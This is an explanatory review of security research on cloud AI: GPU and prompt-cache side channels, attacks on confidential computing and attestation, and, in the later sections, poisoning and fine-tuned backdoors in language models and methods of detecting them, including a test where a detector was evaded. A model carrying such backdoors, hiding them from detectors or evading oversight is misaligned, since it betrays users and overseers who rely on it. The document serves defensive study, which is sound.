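Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions with separate computing and memory resources, so that several tenants can use it. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested MIG on Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. It found that the partitions shared both the hardware that counts memory accesses and the driver that moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. An attacker needed only a partition on the same GPU, not administrator rights.

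Cooperating programs in two partitions exchanged 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors. The higher speed could send a page of text in under two seconds, but a terabyte would take 16 years. A victim who wasn't cooperating leaked much less. The researchers could tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running about 94% of the time. When they trained their classifier on a machine at CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on one at the commercial provider Lambda, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. In a test with one small model that handled one prompt at a time, they also estimated the combined length of a prompt and its answer to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

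A cleared tenant in a classified region probably already knows which models are available there, so identifying a neighbour's model would reveal little. The covert channel is more serious because it can carry any text the sender chooses. Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the information was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require tenants to share that connection. Nvidia's argument about coarseness is reasonable for the side channel but doesn't apply to the covert channel.

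Tenants who each have a whole GPU still share other parts of the server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested servers whose tenants had separate Nvidia GPUs with no direct link between them. Both GPUs used the same memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the server's main memory. One tenant could detect the other's traffic there by timing its own reads.

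Cooperating tenants exchanged 20 bits per second almost without error. Against an unwilling victim, the researchers estimated the lengths of a language model's answers, and their ranking by length matched the true one almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). That result counts only the runs in which their software could separate one request from the next, which were six out of nine with the larger models. The method failed when two requests ran at once. With some models, the researchers could also infer refusals, because these were short. Accuracy reached 95.5% for one small model, where guessing would score 50%, but the method could not detect refusals by Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden requests at full length.

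The leak also depended on how the operator ran the model. It appeared when a model kept part of its data in main memory and wrote to that memory steadily. The researchers also tested a production system, the serving software vLLM with an add-on called LMCache, under four kinds of load, and did no better than chance. A government service would probably resemble that system more than the set-ups that leaked. Song and colleagues planned to notify the hardware and cloud companies but reported no completed disclosure, so there is no vendor response to assess. Putting the tenants on separate memory controllers was an effective defence, cutting the delay that revealed the victim from 336 billionths of a second to 0.3.

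An earlier attack, NVBleed, used NVLink itself for side and covert channels between GPUs. Providers can avoid it by giving every GPU in a linked group to the same tenant, and Nvidia's reply about PAGE404 implies that they do.

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) targeted a more specific secret: whether an operator had instructed an AI agent to ask permission before taking consequential actions. Someone planning to hide malicious instructions in documents would want to know which agents act without asking. Using a separate program on the same Nvidia A100 GPU, the researchers identified the setting with 94% accuracy, again compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 89% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either setting, so that its visible behaviour did not reveal the setting.

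However, their attacker already knew the model, the two possible instructions and the exact task, and no other tenant was using the GPU. The attack also tripled the victim's typical response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would almost certainly notice. A gentler version slowed responses by about half, but its accuracy fell to 62.5%. The researchers got no usable signal when they attacked from another GPU or a neighbouring MIG partition, so the partitions that PAGE404 crossed stopped PolicySniff. Fu and colleagues recommend enforcing the approval rule in separate software outside the model. This removed the timing clue in their test, and it would be sensible anyway because a model might not follow its instructions.

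### Leaks between users of one model

Prompts have leaked through the serving software's cache. Before a language model answers, it computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same text, so a service can save time by storing those results in a key-value cache and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. If the service reuses them across users, one user can infer from an unusually quick reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker with an ordinary account can test guesses this way and gradually piece together what the other person wrote.

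*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of three such attacks. PromptPeek had average success rates of 95% to 99%, depending on which part of the prompt it targeted, and needed 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch's success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law. At 113 to 306 requests per token, a 500-word page of about 650 tokens would take roughly 70,000 to 200,000 requests, so a service that limits or monitors requests per user has a good chance of noticing. Recovering a few missing words in an otherwise predictable prompt would take far fewer requests.

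Chu and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies as reusing stored results when prompts begin with the same text, with storage times from five minutes to several days. The attack works only if one customer's stored results speed up another's replies, and the list doesn't show which companies allow that. Random delays are a poor remedy because delays long enough to hide the speed difference would cancel most of the time the cache saves.

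Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak between users, but in the researchers' tests it increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 2% to 9% with a medium-sized model and by 8% to 39% with a larger one. Their alternative, SafeKV, treats all stored text as private at first, then checks each piece with simple rules, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, a large one. Only text that passes is shared with other users, and the system stops sharing it if someone seems to be probing. Compared with complete separation, SafeKV cut the added delay by up to 41% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

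Those gains suit a public chatbot, but selective sharing looks like a poor fit for classified work. SafeKV's detector looks mainly for personal details such as phone numbers and identity documents. An operator can add project names to its rules, but a sentence made up of ordinary words can still be secret because of what it reveals about a plan. An agency would be safer separating the caches completely, at least between groups with different clearances, even though users would wait longer.

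### What the attacker needs

The processor and GPU attacks require co-location: the attacker and the victim must be on the same machine. The cloud company's software decides where each workload runs, and a customer usually can't choose which other customers share its machine. *Rain* avoided this difficulty because Hertogh and colleagues put their own attacker and victims together on servers they had rented outright, so as not to endanger anyone else's data. Their attack succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts, but that rate doesn't account for the chance of an attacker getting onto the victim's machine in the first place.

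Other researchers have shown that attackers can improve their chance of sharing a machine with a target. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) traces this work from Ristenpart and colleagues, who got their own virtual machines placed beside chosen targets on AWS, to later tests on Google's Cloud Run. The paper studies serverless computing, in which customers supply code and the provider chooses a machine each time the code runs. It presents an attack strategy that works against several kinds of placement software, and a low-overhead change to that software that tends to keep different customers on separate machines.

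An attacker also has to run their own code on the machine. A cleared contractor who rents virtual machines in a classified region can do this, but an analyst who only types questions into a chat window can't. The analyst could still try to exploit a shared prompt cache, which doesn't require co-location in the usual sense.

A classified region's barriers mostly stop outsiders, and a cleared insider could still copy out a stolen page by hand. Co-location may even be easier there. Tenants at IL6 may share servers, and a region with fewer servers and customers probably gives each tenant a better chance of being placed on the same server as a particular other tenant. Public documents don't show which processors these regions use or how quickly they receive fixes.

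A dedicated server, which a provider reserves for one customer, keeps out other customers' virtual machines but doesn't fix the flaw. AWS and Google confirmed to Hertogh and colleagues that their dedicated servers use the same hardware and software as their shared ones and differ only in whose virtual machines they run. If an agency puts several programmes on its dedicated server, one infected virtual machine could still attack the others. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while the machine processes it, adds another layer of protection but has also been attacked.

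| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Region for cleared tenants, with shared servers | Attacks by the public and by ordinary customers | Attacks by a cleared tenant, or by code planted in a cleared tenant's software |
| One GPU per tenant in a shared server | PolicySniff, and leaks between partitions such as PAGE404 | Timing leaks through shared memory, and processor attacks such as L1TF Reloaded |
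| One server per agency | Processor and GPU attacks by other agencies on the same server | The same attacks between the agency's own programmes |
| One server per programme | Attacks between programmes on the same server | Prompt leaks, if the programmes use one model service with a shared cache |
| A separate prompt cache for each user | Recovery of other users' prompts from quick replies | All of the processor and GPU attacks |

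At IL6, DISA requires only that the region be reserved for cleared tenants. An agency that wants its own servers or separate prompt caches would have to arrange them with its provider, and no public record shows how many agencies have done so.

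## Experiments on shielding data and models from the cloud operator

Giving each programme its own server keeps other tenants out, but the cloud company still runs the server. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can read and write all of the customer's memory. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, such as an engineer or an intruder with an engineer's password, can copy a prompt or a set of weights while the machine is using it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that background checks and access audits restrain the people but do not remove this technical ability.

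To shield data and models from operators, cloud companies can build servers that operators cannot access, or they can use chips that encrypt memory with keys the operator never holds.

### Removing the operator's way in

AWS takes the first approach with Nitro, the combination of special hardware and a minimal hypervisor that runs its modern virtual machines. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can only send a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Every command needs authorisation and is logged. As a result, engineers can't investigate a fault on a live server, and in rare cases they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

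Customers can't check this for themselves, so AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review of Nitro's design. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists the seven claims that NCC Group examined, including that no employee can log in and that servers run only tested and signed software. NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". The review is good evidence about the design in 2022, but it can't show that the code has no mistakes or that every server matches the design.

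AWS can also change the software on its servers by signing and sending out a new version, but no employee can put code directly on a server. An insider would have to get a malicious change through testing and signing, which is much harder than logging in.

In 2026 AWS added mathematical proof to its protections for customers' data. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS has proved that the component's code stops anyone unauthorised from reading or changing a virtual machine's data, in every possible case and not just those tested. The proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. The component runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect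 the code and the proofs.

### Encrypting memory against the operator

Confidential computing requires the customer to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it separates the company that runs the chip from both the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. The main server versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect whole virtual machines, and Intel's older SGX, which protects parts of programs.

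In AMD's version, a small security processor inside the main chip creates a key for each virtual machine and keeps it hidden from the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. It also records which memory belongs to which virtual machine, so the hypervisor can't secretly swap one piece for another. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can switch it off. Asad and colleagues also list side channels among the remaining risks.

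Nvidia offers a similar mode on its recent GPUs. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that this mode encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and between linked GPUs. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory because the GPU reads them constantly, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Access controls protect them there instead. The protection covers only a single group of linked GPUs, so a model spread across several groups needs separate encryption for the network between them, and a single unprotected machine in the cluster breaks the guarantee.

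### How attestation works

An operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was a protected one. Attestation is meant to expose this. On AMD's chips it works as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of its initial contents. This hash is the measurement.
2. The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key that derives from a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture.
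3. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, checks the signature against AMD's certificates to confirm that a genuine AMD chip produced the report.
4. The customer compares the measurement with the one expected from the approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the customer sends the machine its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* covers this last step.

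Weights often reach the machine after it has started. The first measurement then doesn't include them, so the measured software has to check their hash before loading them. That check gives the customer hardware-backed evidence of which weights are running. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of check as a defense against model swaps.

Like any hash check, this identifies the software and weights but can't show that either is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues note that a machine running backdoored software will correctly report that software's measurement, with no sign that anything is wrong. A model delivered with a backdoor would also pass every step above.

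The customer also has to trust AMD to have built a chip that works as claimed, kept its root keys secret and written sound firmware, the chip's built-in software. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret used to derive the signing key from AMD's Milan server chips. Asad and colleagues say that an attacker with this secret can forge reports for those chips.

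A genuine attestation report may still come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a customer checked a legitimate server but then sent encrypted data to a compromised one. The protocol checks which software a server runs, but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected products include Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

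### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows language models on Nvidia GPUs, but measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced an H100's throughput by 4% to 8%, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a loss of 11.5% to 20.2% with many simultaneous requests. The larger of the two models it tested also reached its maximum load sooner with confidential computing on.

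Differences in set-up probably explain much of the variation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so has an interest in the lower figure. Still, even a 20% loss seems tolerable for a service that handles secrets, and an agency could make it up by buying more GPUs.

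### Attacks that need only software

The most serious attacks are those an operator can carry out without physical access to the hardware, because confidential computing is supposed to stop such an operator. Three recent attacks defeated AMD's SEV-SNP this way.

Fabricked, an attack reported by Tom's Hardware, works through the firmware that starts the server. Cloud companies control that firmware, so AMD treats it as untrusted in its threat model. The attack allowed a malicious host to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) achieved similar results by a different method and could also change the protected memory, which might let an operator alter a model after it had passed attestation. *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache, and AMD responded by listing the flaw as a vulnerability.

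Chip makers can often fix faults like these with updates, as they did with earlier ones. But the cloud operator installs those updates, and the customer is trying not to rely on trusting the operator. A customer should therefore withhold secrets from any machine whose attestation report shows old firmware.

### Attacks with access to the server

Researchers published four more attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers built with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers built WireTap, which Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares with Battering RAM. They then built TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise in *TEE.fail*. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe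 the newest attack in *DDRop*.

| Attack | Server memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, the older type | Under €50 | Extracted data protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | No more than about $1,000 | Worked out the contents of some memory encrypted by Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Stole Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD |
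| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read and changed protected memory under Intel TDX, and forged its attestation |

An earlier study put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and say that hobbyists could do the same.

The attacks exploit compromises that chip makers made to encrypt the very large memories of servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which lets an observer learn from the repetitions. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied the result each time, but they protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas the server version protects up to a terabyte. DDRop instead replaces encrypted data with an older copy, which the processor accepts because it has no way to check that the data is current.

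TEE.fail does the most damage to attestation. The researchers extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system rated as trusted, which let them sign false reports for any other machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected work, by using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The GPU's protection was therefore no stronger than the processor's.

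An attacker using DDRop needs one short visit to install the board and must also control the server's software. De Meulemeester and colleagues could read another customer's virtual machine and then restore it so that its owner saw no sign of tampering, though The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed this only in TDX's default mode. Intel's stronger, optional mode blocks this attack, but the researchers could still make their own backdoored virtual machine pass as an approved one. That would matter to a government that relied on attestation to detect a swapped model.

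### What the makers exclude

Intel and AMD answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing chips.

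AMD excludes physical attacks from its security guarantees, but it has sometimes defended against them anyway. It added a check at start-up after BadRAM, a memory attack from 2024. In December 2025 it released updates against another physical attack, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too.

Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Asad and colleagues reply, in effect, that the makers always assumed an honest host. But the same company now usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, so customers who use enclaves because they distrust its software must still trust its technicians. The makers did publish that they exclude physical attacks, but Schneier is right about the consequence for customers, whom confidential computing can protect from many of the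 cloud company's staff but not from the company itself.

That is still useful against insiders. A large cloud company probably has many more people who can administer a server remotely than people who can physically open it. The interposer attacks generally require control of both the software and the hardware, so a provider that never gives both to the same person would force an insider to find an accomplice. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other sites. Classified regions should do better still because their staff are cleared. The SL5 draft's rule that two people must always be present would also make it harder to install a device unseen.

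Guards can't block every route to a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant an interposer in a server during transit, or that the authorities could compel a provider to give them access. Compelled access should concern any government whose secrets are on servers in another country.

Guarding one building does not protect attestation either, because an attacker can use a key stolen from a machine elsewhere to sign a false report for a machine inside. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept reports only from a list of processors they know to be in secure places. This should be easier in a classified region, where the provider knows every server, than in a public cloud. The government would still need its own copy of the list, or it would again be trusting the operator.

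### Scrambling the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is designed to make stolen weights useless and doesn't require special hardware. AI software normally stores a model's weights in GPU memory in large, continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can reassemble the model fairly easily. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across the memory, and can reshuffle them while the model is running. It also slows copying by filling the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic.

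The researchers tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. When the GPUs ran ordinary software, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

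The researchers also tested an attacker who listens to the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Without CloakLM, this attacker rebuilt a small two-way classifier perfectly. When CloakLM shuffled the model's layers, the rebuilt copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. But the researchers simulated the listening device in software, and the classifier was far simpler than a language model.

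CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers. It added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to their loading time, which seems minor for a model that then runs for weeks.

Jain and colleagues describe their aim as raising the thief's costs, "not secrecy", and would count it a success if rebuilding the stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one. Their tests don't establish that, because eight hours of work costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A state that had copied the scrambled memory could work on it for months and look for a better way to sort the pieces.

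The method also depends on a trustworthy operating system and hypervisor, since anyone who controls those can locate the pieces. It therefore does not protect against the operator who runs the hypervisor, and is better suited to stopping a technician who taps the hardware or an intruder on a neighbouring machine. It does little to protect the government's own data either, because it scrambles the weights but not users' prompts.

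## Experiments on altering a model and detecting the change

Encrypting or scrambling a model's weights makes them harder to copy, but an attacker may instead want to change how the model behaves, which requires altering the weights or the data used to train it. This could happen while the developer trains the model, while the finished weights are in storage or on their way to a data centre, or after a server has loaded them into memory. The timing largely determines who could have made the change and whether a government could notice it.

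### Poisoned training data

Most of a language model's learning happens in pre-training, when it processes enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to plant a backdoor in the model. Researchers in earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

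*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to backdoor. The experiment trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models received proportionally more text, as they would at a real developer, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

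The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, because the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well as a clean version on standard tests.

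These experiments show that planting a simple backdoor takes little data, but not that the backdoor would remain in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned pre-trained models through the long safety training that commercial models receive. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Gibberish is also much easier to teach than, say, a tendency to play down one country's military strength, and nobody knows whether subtler behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

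### Altered weights

Someone with access to the finished weights can fine-tune a copy and replace the original with it, without having to influence the training data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out that different teams usually handle each stage of a model's development and store the model separately between stages. Loose permissions or missing signatures on that storage could let an insider alter the weights unnoticed.

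In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give a good idea of how well such altered models work. They fine-tuned backdoors into six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, making about 800 altered versions. They were studying poisoned fine-tuning data, but an insider who fine-tuned a stored copy would end up with the same kind of model.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the best backdoor for mislabelling dangerous messages as safe worked 96% of the time, and the best one for complying with harmful requests worked 40% of the time. An attempt to give the same model a hostile tone on command almost completely failed. But a backdoor that made it hostile towards one named person worked every time, and it needed no secret phrase because any mention of the person activated it. If an analyst's model had a similar bias about one foreign leader, it would be hard to tell that someone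 had planted it.

The altered models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean versions' scores, so testers who look only at the average probably wouldn't notice anything odd. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, which testers might notice if they look at each score separately.

### Faults in a GPU's memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge, in closely packed rows. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate GPU, Nvidia's A6000. They caused only eight flips, but a single flip in a sensitive place cut the accuracy of five image-recognition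 models by 56% to 80%, depending on the model.

The attack worked only if the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and the GPU's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair errors, and Nvidia recommended turning it on. Three later attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, went beyond damaging data and took control of the computer hosting the GPU, but they also worked only when error correction was off.

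Error correction did not stop the newest attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia GPU models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fall close together, and the hardware can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but may miss three. The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and in a test with a single tenant they took control of the host computer, which would give an ordinary tenant the access of a privileged operator.

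GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, which the H100 and similar server chips use. Frontier models usually run on such chips, so the attack is more of a threat to smaller models on cheaper hardware. Both studies caused crude damage or a takeover, but neither planted a hidden behaviour in a language model. GPUHammer does cite earlier work that created backdoors by flipping bits.

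Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS. Nvidia planned to publish a security notice on 25 August. Stronger error correction and newer memory designs would help against the attack. Until those are in place, administrators can watch the GPU's error counts, because a sudden jump in corrected errors may mean an attack is under way. An agency could avoid the shared-GPU version of the attack by giving each tenant its own GPU.

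### What hashes and signatures catch

A hash check reveals altered weights only if someone has kept the correct hash where the attacker can't change it. If the file and its hash are in the same storage, an insider can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. A cloud engineer who swaps the weights can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the developer's key.

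If the software that loads a model checks its signature every time, altering the weights in storage or in transit becomes very difficult. The check is less useful at other points.

| Point of alteration | Who might do it | Would a signature check at loading catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text gets into the training set | No |
| Unfinished model, between training stages | An insider at the developer | Only if the developer also signs and checks each stage |
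| Finished weights, after signing | An operator or intruder with access to storage or transfers | Yes, unless the attacker has the signing key |
| GPU memory, after loading | A tenant on the same GPU, or a privileged operator | No, because the stored file has not changed |

A memory fault lasts only until someone reloads the model from a clean file. A change made before signing is worse because the developer signs the poisoned model, which then passes every later check.

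The Coalition for Secure AI recommends starting earlier, by signing each checkpoint (a saved version of the unfinished model), verifying it before the next stage of training, and recording hashes of the training data. This would catch an insider who tampered with a checkpoint between stages and help investigators work out when a problem began. But hashes would not reveal that a web page was poisoned before the developer first hashed it, and a compromised software package could also alter data before it was hashed. Signatures also don't constrain the developer, who holds the key and whose power over a delivered model has become an issue in court.

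### Why random tests miss a trigger

To find a change made before the model was signed, testers have to look for the hidden behaviour itself. The simplest way is to send the model many prompts and look for bad answers.

Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, so *p* = 0.000001. The chance that *n* independent test prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100,000 prompts this is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905, so testers would miss the trigger about 90% of the time. They would need roughly three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and they would still have to recognise the bad answer.

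A trigger that rare would still appear once or twice a day on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat platform, if each of its almost 1.7 million users sent one prompt a day.

An attacker who plans to send the trigger personally can choose a much rarer one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^45 possible nine-token sequences, so nobody would find the phrase by sending random ones.

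Targeted methods work better when something narrows the search. For example, the model may have memorised some of the poisoned data, or it may respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger or process them in an unusual way internally. Testers may also know which bad behaviour they are looking for.

### Searching for a trigger with the weights in hand

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses several of these clues. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and testers can get them to output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal activity. Testers need the model's weights but don't need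 to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

Microsoft tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is probably the best public result for detection without prior knowledge, though 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner had more trouble with a backdoor that made models write insecure code, because the output differed each time. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models with this backdoor. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

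The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their method trains a public model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation never learns the hidden behaviour. Testers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those where the models' internal activity differs most.

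The difference also appears on prompts close to the trigger, which gives the method its advantage over random testing. One test model quoted the villain when users professed love for Harry Potter, and other prompts about the books also showed the difference. A tester could therefore narrow the search without guessing the exact trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and measured how many of the relevant groups reached the top ten, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide from it without weakening the backdoor. However, the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Most of their models had around 7 billion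 parameters. The method gives testers a list of places to look, but a person still has to work out what is wrong.

Hughes and colleagues gave their testers the weights and told them what kind of bad behaviour to expect. The testers tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often each one produced that behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that testers could find it unaided. It is feasible to try every word in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three automated methods that build up a trigger step by step found general ways of making the model misbehave, but never found the planted trigger.

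Triggers based on a subject are easier to come across. A model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

Most of these success rates come from backdoors that nobody had tried to hide from the detector. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 very small backdoored models by examining their weights without running them. Against an attacker who knew the method, the same test found none of 16, and Khilar concluded that evading it had no downside for the attacker.

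### The intelligence agencies' own programme

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research agency, has studied this problem through a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. University and company teams built detectors for hidden backdoors, and the organisers then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. This makes the results more trustworthy than researchers' tests of their own methods.

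Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that statistical analysis of the weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that causes it, was the most successful approach overall, but it needs a lot of computing power. In the October 2024 round on large language models, the detectors scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Microsoft's later scanner did much better, although on different models.

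The programme also found that clean models can acquire triggers by accident. If the cows in a model's training images nearly always stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that just like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but an agency would have difficulty telling whether someone had planted it.

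Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor, even one that has been found, an unsolved problem. In one of the ToxScreen experiments, cutting out parts of the models reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Reloading the signed copy of a model helps only if the backdoor was added after signing. Otherwise the signed copy has the backdoor too, and the developer may have to retrain the model from an older version.

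### Watching for the behaviour in use

Testers could also monitor the model for its reaction to the trigger, without finding the trigger first. The monitor reads the model's internal activity on every prompt, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is.

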